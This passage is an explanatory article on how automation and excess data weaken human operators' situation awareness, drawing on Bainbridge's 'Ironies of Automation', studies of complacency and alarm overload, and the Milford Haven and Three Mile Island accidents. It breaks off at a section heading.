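# How automation that shows too much data can weaken its overseers' understanding

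## What must an overseer know, and why does automation make it harder?

Automated systems run much of the equipment in power stations, chemical plants, ships and airliners. In nearly all of them, a human overseer, or operator, still watches the machine and has to step in when it goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked what the overseer needs to know.

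An operator can have every reading on the screen, all of them correct, and still not know what is happening. The operator also needs to understand how the readings relate to one another and where they are heading. Automation can weaken this understanding in several ways that are easy to confuse. The system may deliver more data than anyone can interpret, the operator may take too little part in the work to form a picture of it, or the operator may have lost the necessary skill through lack of practice. A better alarm screen would help with the excess data but not with the lack of practice.

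### A tank, three numbers and a leak

For example, an operator in a small chemical plant is watching a 1,000-litre tank fill. Her screen shows that the tank is 62 per cent full and that liquid enters at 40 litres a minute and leaves at 25.

Her mental model is her knowledge of how the system works, which she keeps from one shift to the next and uses to explain and predict the system's behaviour. It includes the fact that the level rises by the difference between inflow and outflow, as well as things no gauge shows, such as the inlet valve's tendency to stick in cold weather.

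Situation awareness is her grasp of the present state. Researchers have never settled on one definition, but a widely used one has three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding them, and projecting what comes next. Perceiving means reading the 62, the 40 and the 25. Understanding means seeing that the tank is gaining 15 litres a minute, as it should at this point in the batch. Projecting means working out that the tank, with 380 litres of space left, will be full in about 25 minutes. The second and third levels depend on the mental model, because someone who did not know how the flows and the level relate would not think to do the subtraction.

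Now suppose that ten minutes later the level reads 72 per cent. Inflow and outflow have not changed, every reading is within its normal range, and no alarm sounds. But at 15 litres a minute, the level should have reached 77 per cent. Fifty litres are unaccounted for, because of either a leak or a faulty meter. An operator can see all the data and still miss the problem unless they predicted the level and compared the reading with that prediction.

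Making such predictions takes effort. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues that awareness comes from active attention and inference, so maintaining it is part of a crew's mental workload (the demand a task places on the mind). It also argues that automation relieved crews of having too much to do and track, but gave them the new burden of overseeing what the machine did, which takes discipline and thought.

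### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects this kind of knowledge. It mainly covers process industries such as chemicals and power, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge, a psychologist, used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

Her argument begins with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove her from the system. The designer automates what he can specify and leaves the operator the tasks he could not think how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and he may have given little thought to supporting her in them. She usually still has to check that the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it is not. In the plant, a controller now holds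 the tank at 80 per cent by adjusting the inlet valve. The operator no longer fills the tank herself, but she is there in case the controller fails or meets a fault that its designer did not foresee.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly from one level to another with very few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Something has probably already gone wrong when the operator takes over, so if the level starts to swing, the operator has to work out whether the plant is faulty or whether they are just out of practice.

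Diagnosis also takes skill, which fades without use. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they acquire diagnostic knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Researchers have since tried to measure such losses among experts.

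Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for what an operator carries in her head about the current state of the process. It consists of the results of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, rather than raw data. Instead of the readings 62, 40 and 25, the operator who fills the tank by hand remembers that it will be full at about ten past, that she must close the inlet just before then, and that she should check the sticking valve first. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once has no time to do this, and acts on minimal information. Adding readings to the screen does not solve the problem, because she is missing predictions and decisions that the screen never showed.

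Bainbridge thought an operator could not keep her picture of the system up to date just by watching closely, and cited Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, published in 1950. Even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for rare faults, and somebody has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. A traditional way to force attention was to make the operator keep a written log but, as Bainbridge remarked, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

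Automatic control can also hide the fault. Suppose the tank springs a slow leak while the controller is holding the level at 80 per cent. As the leak grows, the controller opens the inlet valve further and the level stays at 80. The level starts to fall only when the valve is fully open, and by then no reserve is left. Bainbridge called this camouflage and concluded that automatic systems should monitor for unusual movements of this sort and, when they fail, should fail obviously.

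The last difficulty, one of principle, is that nobody can check in real time that a computer is following its rules when it makes fully specified decisions faster than a person, over more dimensions and by more exact criteria. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Where the operator must monitor the details, she argued, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Researchers now discuss part of this demand as transparency, meaning how much a system shows of its state, reasoning, plans and uncertainty.

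Operators do not always accept a monitoring role. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She considered monitoring one of the worst types of job because it is very boring but very responsible, and gives operators no chance to gain or keep the abilities they need to handle that responsibility.

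This does not mean that automation always harms performance, and the studies Bainbridge cites have mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that people did better with manual control when they had a single control loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. The paper's argument draws on other people's findings and on observation, and some of its steps have stronger support than others. The half-hour limit on attention rests on experiments, while the account of the plant with the restless night shift is an anecdote.

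### How her claims have fared

Barry Strauch, who had retired from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, reviewed her paper more than thirty years later in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). He found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited her paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's well-known 1980 paper on flight-deck automation. Citations measure influence, but a much-cited claim can be wrong, so Strauch's comparison of her predictions with accidents is more interesting.

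One of them closely matches Bainbridge's passage on manual skill. The captain and staff captain of a cruise ship had entered the wrong sea state into the automated navigation system, and the ship began to wander. Alarms showed that it had reached its turn limit, so the two officers raised the limit, which silenced the alarms and allowed the rudder to swing wider. They then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the turns grew much larger. The second mate, who knew nothing of the settings, switched the system off and steered by hand, as crews learn to do with automation they do not understand. His corrections set up an oscillation that heeled the ship to 24 degrees and injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Bainbridge had written that an operator who takes over may set the process oscillating and then struggle to tell a fault in the system from an error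 of his own.

In an earlier case, a Boeing 747-SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot made larger and larger corrections for the uneven thrust to hold the course, until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the crew recovered it only seconds before it would have hit the sea. Strauch presents this as a failure of attention after hours of monitoring. The case fits Bainbridge's point about camouflage at least as well, because the autopilot's corrections had hidden the problem until they reached their limit.

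Strauch also describes a problem that Bainbridge, who worried about good skills fading, had not foreseen. In 1994 a turboprop airliner crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio. Its captain had failed his first flight examination for each of the two posts he had held at the airline, and he habitually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. The autopilot did not control airspeed, which for at least the previous 90 days he had managed in weather that let him see outside. In cloud and light snow, he watched the flight path, which the autopilot was holding correctly, and let the airspeed fall below stall speed. His skill seems to have been weak from the start, and the automation had kept anyone from seeing it.

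These cases show that the failures she described do happen, but not how often, or whether automation made matters worse on balance. Strauch calls the article a tribute and picks accidents that fit her argument, and accident reports don't cover flights where an autopilot kept a tired crew from crashing.

### Names for the failures

Researchers now have separate terms for several things that Bainbridge described together.

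People who have been watching a process rather than controlling it take over more slowly or less well, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. The second mate on the cruise ship is an example, and experimenters have produced the effect in the laboratory. Its severity may depend on the degree of automation, which is how much of the work of gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting the machine does. A gauge on the tank only gathers information, while a controller that reads the level and moves the valve does all four.

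Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants, so an operator who seldom checks a controller that almost never fails may be using her attention sensibly. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation without weighing the evidence against it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate the two by the kind of mistake the machine makes. An operator shows automation bias if she opens the inlet on the system's advice when the tank is nearly full. It is complacency if the high-level alarm fails to sound and she misses the rising level because she was relying on it.

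Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. For example, a young operator may never learn to fill a tank by hand because the automation has always done it.

### Do the names explain anything?

Terms like these may only redescribe a failure while appearing to explain it. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made this criticism of their own field in *Human factors and folk models*, using complacency as their main example.

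Dekker and Hollnagel complain first that concepts such as complacency replace one label with another, whereas a scientific account would break a large idea down into specific things that someone can measure. If we say the operator missed the leak because she was complacent, and our only evidence of her complacency is that she missed the leak, the explanation is circular. Second, such an explanation can't be falsified, because if every missed leak demonstrates complacency and every detected leak demonstrates its absence, no observation could count against it. Third, they say people apply these concepts to situations they were never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel propose to put less weight on states of mind, which researchers can only infer, and more on characteristics of performance. For the tank, that might mean recording where the operator looked, how often, and how long she took to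 act after the level went wrong.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many empirical studies support each concept and that researchers can measure each through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, with computational models as a supplement. They also held that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence could refute them.

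An investigator who infers lost situation awareness from a crash alone, then uses it to explain the crash, is reasoning in a circle. Measuring awareness separately from performance avoids this. An experimenter can pause a simulation of a tank, blank the screen, and ask the operator what the level is, whether it is where it should be, and where it will be in ten minutes. Her answers measure her awareness before anyone knows whether she will catch the leak. She might answer well and still miss it, or answer badly and catch it by luck. If good answers turned out to have nothing to do with catching leaks, that would count against the concept. The charge that nothing could count against situation awareness therefore looks wrong, provided that somebody takes the measurement.

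However, complacency, the example on which Dekker and Hollnagel built their case, is not one of the three concepts that Parasuraman and colleagues set out to defend in their reply. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, provides a defence. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Someone could test this claim and find it false, since the effect should shrink when the competing tasks are taken away. The finding also separates complacency from the lapse that Bainbridge took from the vigilance studies, because the complacent operator misses a fault while busy with something else, whereas Bainbridge's operator misses it because nothing has happened for half an hour.

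*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer simulation of human performance under automation. The simulation does more than label the decline in monitoring. It reproduces the decline and how it depends on how much the machine's reliability varies, how complex the task is, and whether the operator gets control back from time to time. Still, reproducing known results is easier than predicting new ones. According to the article, the empirical findings had until then lacked a strong psychological theory, which was a large part of Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint.

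The argument matters outside the laboratory because investigations, inquests and court cases have accused practitioners of "losing situation awareness", a technical-sounding phrase that can serve to blame them. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to a later article by Dekker, keeps the concept but argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. On that view, an inquiry into the overflowing tank would examine what the gauges, alarm settings and shift handover together made it possible to know, as well as what the operator was aware of.

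Two of the critics, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), restate Bainbridge's ironies with approval in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They use them to criticise the whole field of human factors, which in their view treats the variability of human performance as a defect when no system could run without it. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Before every procedure, the staff had to assign the labels, zero the sensors and arrange the channels in a particular window, or they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so regularly that they came to call the result the "normal" screen. Critics and defenders of situation awareness could both accept that description, but they disagree about whether it helps to add that the teams were protecting their situation awareness. Adding this helps if someone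 has measured the awareness, but it explains very little when it is only a judgement made after an accident.

### Two different worries about displays

Bainbridge had two conflicting worries about giving operators better displays, the obvious remedy when they lack a mental picture of the process.

In a plant with many control loops, an operator needs alarms to find the right part quickly, and preferably some automatic analysis of those alarms as well. But Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights will confuse the operator more than they help. The extreme case is now called an alarm flood, a burst of alarms too fast for operators to assess each one. It is one form of data overload, in which data arrive faster than a person can interpret them and relate them to one another.

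Bainbridge also wondered how much an operator would learn about a process from a display so well designed that she could take it in without thinking. Research on memory suggested that people remember material better the more they have to process its meaning. Suppose a green bar labelled "filling normally, 25 minutes left" replaces the tank's three numbers. The bar is quick to read and usually right, but it also does the subtraction and the projection for the operator. After a year, she may never have had to work out how the two flows and the level relate, and when the bar is wrong or the screen is dark, she will have no prediction of her own to rely on. Bainbridge presented this concern as speculation. She accepted that a display matched to the operator's way of thinking always supports rapid reactions, but asked whether it also builds the knowledge needed in abnormal conditions.

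When an operator faces more red lights than she can interpret, the usual remedy is to have the machine filter, group, rank and summarise the alarms. Carried far enough, this produces the green bar, which leaves her nothing to interpret. The remedy for the green bar is to leave her some of the interpreting or give her regular spells of hands-on control, but extra interpreting would add to her overload during an alarm flood.

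The conflict is only partial. Forty alarms about the same broken pump teach an operator no more than one does, so removing thirty-nine of them doesn't reduce her understanding. An overview display, which shows how the main parts of a process relate so that contradictions between readings are visible, can also save her from searching for those contradictions while still leaving her to work out what they mean. For the tank, it might show the two flows beside the level, and mark the level implied by the flows next to the gauge reading. She would see the missing fifty litres at a glance, but would still have to decide whether the cause was a leak or a bad meter.

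A flood of alarms does its damage within minutes, and a simulator exercise will reveal it. A display that is too easy would do its damage over months or years, and it might well score best in the same exercise, because such exercises tend to reward quick, correct responses to faults the designers already know about. Bainbridge pointed out, however, that an operator who gets frequent alarms throughout the day gains a great deal of experience in controlling and thinking about the process as part of her normal work. An operator who hardly ever has to intervene doesn't get that experience, which is why Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

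## How can more data leave a person understanding less?

Extra data can leave an operator understanding less because she has to look at a reading and think about it before she knows whether it matters, and this takes time she needs for the others. The surplus would be harmless only if she could tell which readings to ignore without examining them. Data overload can therefore damage her situation awareness even when every reading is correct, her skills are fresh and she is fully involved in the work.

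### Less time for each item

Intelligence analysts, who piece together reports to judge what is happening in other countries, work under this pressure all the time. In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) describe an analyst who had 24 hours to report everything known about the command structure of a country that no analyst had ever monitored. His keyword search returned 42,000 documents. He estimated that he could scan 15,000 messages in a day. Even if he worked all 24 hours, he would have less than six seconds for each message and would miss nearly two-thirds of the documents.

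An overseer with too much data to read carefully can skim everything or leave some of it unread. Skimming lets the overseer perceive the facts but leaves no time to understand them. Leaving items unread has a less obvious drawback, which a small calculation illustrates.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that twelve items arrive every minute and an operator takes ten seconds to interpret each, so she reads half of them. Suppose also that she picks items at random, each independently of the others. If a single faulty reading reveals a problem, she has a 50 per cent chance of seeing it. If the problem appears only as a contradiction between two readings, she must read both, and her chance is a half times a half, or 25 per cent. For a pattern across three readings, it is 12.5 per cent. In general, if she reads a share *p* of the items, her chance of reading all *k* items in a pattern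 is *p* to the power *k*.

| Items arriving per minute | Share she reads | One faulty reading | Contradiction between two | Pattern across three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | Half | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 24 | A quarter | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |

Once there is more data than she can read, each doubling halves her chance of seeing the single bad reading, but cuts her chance of seeing all three readings in a pattern to an eighth. Understanding falls faster than perception because it depends on several readings at once. To recognise the leak in the 1,000-litre tank, for example, she had to see the level, the inflow and the outflow.

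Real operators don't read at random. One who knows the plant will look at the level and the two flows together, and will catch this leak far more often than one time in eight. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that she notices every contradiction once she has read both halves of it, which is generous. (It is also slightly generous about the odds. If she reads exactly six of the twelve items, her chances are about 23 per cent for the pair and 9 per cent for the three.)

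Whether the overseer ends up worse off also depends on what the extra readings contain. She can compare fifteen pairs, which covers every pair among six readings but only some of the pairs among twelve. If the extra readings only repeat or pad out the old ones, they displace readings she needed. If they contain new information, she misses some of the old relationships but learns some new ones, so she understands a smaller share of what is going on, though not necessarily less in total.

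### Choosing what to read

Patterson, Roth and Woods studied how people choose what to read when they can't read everything. They gave ten professional analysts, with 7 to 30 years' experience, a problem outside their usual subjects. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, exploded about 30 seconds after lift-off because software carried over from the slower Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's horizontal velocity. The analysts had to prepare a short briefing on when and why the accident happened and what its consequences were. They worked from about 2,000 documents, nine of which the researchers had identified as especially informative. The researchers excluded two analysts from the results, one because he investigated a different satellite failure and the other because he would not complete the task.

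The other eight analysts all narrowed the material in much the same way, adding keywords or dates to a search until it returned a manageable number of documents, between 22 and 419. Each opened between 4 and 29 of these, chosen by title and date, and based the briefing on at most four. Titles were a poor guide to quality. The article headed "Europe: Causes of Ariane 5 failure" contained errors about the cause, while "Board faults Ariane 5 software" was one of the best in the collection. Every analyst missed some of the nine best documents without knowing it, because the search results didn't show what the search had left out.

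Four of the eight analysts relied on at least one of the best documents, and none of them made an inaccurate statement in the briefing. The other four made six inaccurate statements between them. The two groups had almost the same average experience, but the accurate group spent 78 minutes on the work and read 22 documents, while the other group spent 32 minutes and read 7. Patterson and colleagues considered nine other explanations for the difference and concluded that the accurate analysts had been more persistent.

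The analysts who read more did better, which is a reason to doubt that data in themselves do harm. Errors were associated with leaving material unread and stopping early. A shortage of time doesn't fully explain this, since the sessions lasted three to four hours and the slowest analysis took 96 minutes. One analyst stopped because he judged from the remaining titles that he would find nothing new. The study shows how overloaded analysts go wrong, but it had only eight participants and no comparison group working from a small set of documents, so it cannot show that the volume of data caused their mistakes.

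When people choose badly, having a machine pick out the relevant items for them is harder than it sounds. Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002) argue in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* that the meaning of data depends on how they relate to a person's interests and expectations, so nobody can label an item relevant or irrelevant once and for all. For example, a tank level of 72 per cent would alarm someone who expected 77 but not someone who expected 72. A filter that passed on only abnormal readings would have left out this reading.

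On this account, overload depends on context as well as volume. Three numbers can be too many for an operator who doesn't know what values to expect, while an experienced operator may cope with dozens. Woods and colleagues argue that each new wave of technology has made overload worse because its designers ignored this dependence on context or tried to get round it. They also hold that "organisation precedes selectivity", meaning that people can pick out what matters only after the data have some structure. An overview display provides some of the structure that a bare list of selected readings lacks.

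The Ariane documents are a good example of why context matters. The rocket was carrying four scientific satellites, and according to early reports, their loss would end the Cluster programme they belonged to. That was a fair account of the prospects in June 1996. Seven months later, the press reported that all four satellites would be rebuilt. Anyone briefing on the consequences now had to treat the early reports as out of date, even though their text had not changed.

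### One report on the screen at a time

Even when a person has read everything she needs, she may not connect it. If the readings are on different screens or pages, she can notice a conflict between them only if she remembers one while she looks at the next.

The analysts' software displayed one report at a time. The man who refused to complete the task did so because there was no printer. He worked by laying printed documents side by side and marking the discrepancies on them. The analysts who carried on without paper mostly dropped this kind of cross-checking or did much less of it, and said they tended to do the same at work when they were busy.

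One of them had to explain why the rocket had veered off course. He read and accepted a report that the guidance system had reset itself in flight and was sending out wrong data. Later he opened an article that contradicted the report, but he gave no sign of noticing. By then he was trying to find out why testing had not revealed the software error. In the illustration above, he would have counted as a success because he had read both conflicting accounts.

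A colleague working on the same question did notice a conflict. In the correct account, the guidance units had shut down, and the rocket had treated their diagnostic messages as steering commands. He preferred this account because it was more recent, came from a more authoritative source, and was not a translation. But he overlooked a supporting article he had already opened, and remarked that the wrong explanation "sounds good".

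Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, observed six operators in a London control room that supplies electricity to railway lines. Each workstation had four screens, which repeated much of the same information. Some of this duplication was useful, because operators compared screens to confirm a failure and see how far it extended. In 18 hours the researchers recorded 22 alarms, 11 of them unexpected. The operators judged that six of the unexpected alarms came with too much information and five with too little.

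Operators took twice as long to deal with alarms that had too much information as with alarms that had too little. Dadashi and colleagues suggest that operators are better at finding a missing piece than at sorting through an excess, or that the displays sorted the information poorly. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on eleven alarms and the operators' own impressions of how much information was excessive. A complicated fault might well produce more information and take longer to fix for reasons unrelated to overload. The shifts were also fairly quiet, far from an alarm flood.

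### Falling back on the familiar

When people cannot check everything, they fill the gaps with what is usually true and rely on the sources they know. One analyst stated in his briefing that insurance would cover the loss of the Cluster satellites, though none of the documents he had opened contained this claim. The satellites were uninsured. Satellites usually are insured, but these were one-off scientific instruments on the first flight of a new rocket.

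The railway operators did something similar with alarms. They matched a new alarm to ones they had dealt with before and, when the match was incomplete, stretched the evidence to make it fit. Maintenance work on the track regularly sets off alarms, so operators who know the schedule expect them. They told the researchers about times when someone had attributed a real, unexpected fault to maintenance work in the same area.

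Such shortcuts work most of the time, which is why experienced people use them. Another analyst correctly assumed that Ariane 5 would eventually replace Ariane 4. The analyst who settled the question of the swivel did so largely by judging the quality of the source. The analysts were mostly comparing reports whose writers had already fitted the facts to an explanation, and they used the date, the wording and the publication to decide whom to believe. Patterson and colleagues had expected them to collect facts and weigh several explanations against those facts.

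Several familiar sources can agree and still mislead an analyst. One analyst opened seven documents, two of which dealt with the future of the Cluster programme. The first quoted a project scientist who said it was over, and the second was vaguer but seemed to point the same way. The analyst wrongly reported that the programme was finished. The standard protection against error is to look for a second independent source, but that would not have helped him because the early sources agreed. He needed a later document, and nothing on the screen indicated that one existed. Few of the analysts looked specifically for updates, although many remarked that early reports of an accident tend to be incomplete.

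### When all the extra data are relevant

None of this directly shows what happens when only the amount of data rises. US Army researchers and their partners tested that in two experiments, using a computer game based on military command. They made sure every extra item was relevant, so clutter could not explain the results.

In the first experiment, 24 civilian employees of an Army laboratory played alone. Each had four units to send across a map divided into squares. A new target appeared every 15 seconds in a fixed, hidden position, and text reports gave its location. Each report had a 50 per cent chance of being right, and a wrong one was out by a single square. One report therefore left the location uncertain, but several together could settle it. If one report put the target at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8.

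Players received one, five or nine reports about each target, and all the reports stayed on the screen. They took an average of 19.05 seconds to capture a target with one report, 21.10 with five and 21.14 with nine. These differences were not statistically significant. If the number of reports made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large about 62 per cent of the time.

The researchers then fed the same reports to an "ideal observer", an algorithm that combined them perfectly while moving its units under the same constraints. It was much faster with five reports than with one, and there was some sign that nine added less. The extra reports therefore contained useful information, but the players got no measurable benefit from it. This rules out the explanation that the players sensibly ignored useless reports. Passive monitoring can't be the reason either, because the players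 controlled the units themselves throughout.

Although the players failed to benefit from more information, this experiment found no reliable evidence that it did them harm. The players were not experienced commanders, who might have combined the reports better. They were also under heavy time pressure, with up to nine reports on a target arriving within 16 seconds. The researchers expected that people doing a simple task without such pressure might keep improving even with fairly large increases in information.

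In the second experiment, 28 pairs of volunteers from a university psychology department split the work, with one player reading the reports and marking likely targets on the map while the other moved the units. In some pairs each player saw only the information for their own role, and in the rest both players saw everything. Sharing everything did not significantly change how fast the pairs captured targets. But players who saw everything rated their own situation awareness lower (3.04 versus 3.32 on a four-point scale) and trusted their partners less (3.42 versus 3.76).

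The researchers suspected that players who could see their partner's information used it to second-guess the partner. In some of these pairs, the player moving the units acted well before the partner on some targets and well after on others. Captures were slower in rounds where this timing varied more. These players may have been trying to do both jobs and falling behind, but the evidence is only a correlation.

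The lower ratings are also hard to interpret, because people who rate their own awareness may be reporting their confidence. A player who can see everything may realise how much she is missing and rate herself lower, even though she understands as much as before. Pausing the game to question the players would have separated understanding from confidence. The researchers didn't do this, but said they would consider an objective measure in future.

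The second experiment also tested how much people depend on knowing which source to trust. The reports came from two sources, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Pairs took 11.20 seconds to capture a target when the screen labelled the sources correctly and 13.24 seconds when there were no labels, but this difference was not reliable. When the labels were swapped, they took 16.97 seconds, significantly longer than in either other condition. Sharing all the information had caused no measurable slowdown. An overloaded person relies heavily on advice about which source to trust because she has little time to check it.

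A railway experiment comes closer to an operator's work with alarms. In *Seeing the woods for the trees*, Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples (2017) trained 31 students to handle simulated high-wind alarms and divided them into three groups. The first group saw only the basic facts they needed. The second could also see related information such as ice warnings. The third could see all of this plus wind speeds at a neighbouring weather station, which might help them predict the next alarm. All the students had to accept or reject alarms by comparing the wind speed with a table, and later to clear alarms by choosing a speed limit for the type of train.

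Extra information made no significant difference to the students' speed or errors when they were accepting alarms, but each increase made them significantly slower at clearing them. Dadashi and colleagues conclude that additional information harms performance more in the later stages of handling an alarm, where people have to reason and decide, than in the earlier stages, where they mostly recognise a pattern. This fits the illustration, in which performance declines most on tasks that depend on relating readings to one another.

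The slower times do not prove that the students understood less, though. A student who took an ice warning into account had to work out a different speed limit, which took some of the extra time. Errors did not rise steadily with the amount of information either. They differed between the first and second groups and between the second and third, but the researchers report no difference between the first and third.

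The students' comments afterwards explain why surplus information is difficult to ignore. All ten in the second group used the optional information, and one explained that "there is an option there and you just want to use it". In the third group, some ignored the extra information while accepting alarms, including one who had felt stressed and wanted only the minimum. Five others used the neighbouring wind speeds to anticipate alarms.

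Clearer evidence of harm comes from a simpler task. Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) gave people the expected temperature each night and asked them to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Some people also received one other kind of information, such as the probability of freezing, and others could request as many kinds as they liked. This last group made worse decisions than the groups given one extra kind. Most of its members asked for several kinds, although many asked for fewer as they learned which were useful.

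People also differ in how much information they can handle. Chewning and Harrell (1990) gave participants four, six or eight pieces of information and asked them to predict whether a firm was heading for financial trouble. About a third showed signs of overload, leaving some of the information unused and deciding less consistently.

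## What happened when control rooms and cockpits flooded their operators with data?

The experiments on surplus data used simple tasks, and the players' and students' mistakes hurt nobody. Accident investigations show how trained operators respond when equipment is failing and a mistake can wreck the plant. At both the Milford Haven refinery in 1994 and the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, operators had far more alarms than they could assess and were wrong about the position of one valve. On Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, an engine burst and warnings filled the pilots' screen, but the pilots landed safely. We can ask how much of the trouble came from the volume of data by comparing what the instruments showed, what the operators believed and what was true.

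### A shut valve at Milford Haven

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales. Lightning started a fire in the unit that supplied the cracking plant, and staff shut that unit down. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated what followed. According to its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, staff shut down every unit of the cracking plant that morning except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. They tried to keep the cracker running. The explosion happened about five hours after the first disturbance.

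One part of the cracker was the debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from petrol. Liquid left it through a control valve, valve B. The control system showed valve B open, but it was shut. Pumps kept sending liquid into the column, none came out, and the column filled. The liquid could then escape only through the pressure-relief system to the flare, the burner in which a refinery gets rid of unwanted gas. On the way it reached a drum meant to catch stray liquid. The flare system was not designed for so much liquid, and the drum's outlet pipe failed when liquid broke through. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon liquid and vapour escaped, met a source of ignition some 110 metres away and exploded. The explosion had put the flare system out of action, so the safest course was to let the fires burn. The last went out on the Tuesday evening.

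The operators acted as though they could still bring the unit back to normal. That would have been reasonable if valve B had been open, since a draining column can recover from a temporary surge. To realize that the valve was not open, they needed some reason to doubt the screen.

The operator of the 1,000-litre tank used a mass balance, which compares what enters a vessel with what leaves it. If the same check had shown liquid entering the debutaniser and none leaving, its operators would have had good evidence that the outlet valve, valve B, was shut, without going outside to look. But no screen showed a mass balance or an overview of the process. The operators would have had to collect the flow readings and do the subtraction themselves while the upset kept changing the numbers.

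### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators on duty faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. If they had divided the alarms evenly, each would have had 4.8 seconds per alarm, less than the intelligence analyst with 42,000 documents had for each message. If interpreting each alarm took ten seconds, the figure used in the earlier sampling example, the two operators could have interpreted 12 of the 25 that arrived each minute.

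The screen made this worse because its alarm summary page held only about 20 alarms. At the average rate of one new alarm every 2.4 seconds, the page's entire contents would have changed in 48 seconds if it had shown every alarm. It left out low-priority alarms, so 48 seconds is the minimum at that rate. If a fifth of the alarms had been low-priority, for example, a complete change would have taken a minute. An operator who turned away for a minute or so to adjust something could have come back to a page of alarms she had never seen.

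These figures cover only the final 11 minutes of an upset that had lasted about five hours. They help to explain why the operators did not rescue the situation at the end, but not why nobody had discovered the shut valve earlier, when there may have been fewer alarms. The count of 275 alarms reflects both how far the upset had gone and how hard it was to follow. As liquid entered pipes and drums that should have held gas, more readings would have gone out of range and set off more alarms.

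The HSE account lists the excessive number of alarms and the missing overview as factors that made the operators' response less effective. It also names poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the cracker running. It does not rank these factors. The operators needed a correct diagnosis only because they were trying to keep the unit running, since they could have stopped it without working out what was wrong.

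### A light at Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was cooled by water kept at a pressure too high for it to boil. A tank connected to the cooling system, called the pressuriser, held water with a cushion of steam above it, and a relief valve at the top could release steam if the pressure rose too high.

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor coolant grew hotter, its pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as it should. The reactor shut itself down within eight seconds. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open.

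A light on the control panel went out when the electric power holding the valve open was cut off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only the command to the valve, and no instrument directly showed the valve's position. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water escaped, more than a third of what the cooling system held. The water left through this valve and through a drain line that the operators were using because they thought the system had too much water.

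Over a hundred alarms went off within minutes during the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the operators had no way of suppressing the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the control room, said afterwards that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel" and that it had given them no useful information. The printer that recorded alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off the end of their scales.

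People had noticed this problem beforehand. While designing the plant, the firm Burns and Roe had recognised the danger of too many alarms but had not resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, an operator at the plant complained to his superiors about the control room, but his employer made no changes.

### Why a leak looked like too much water

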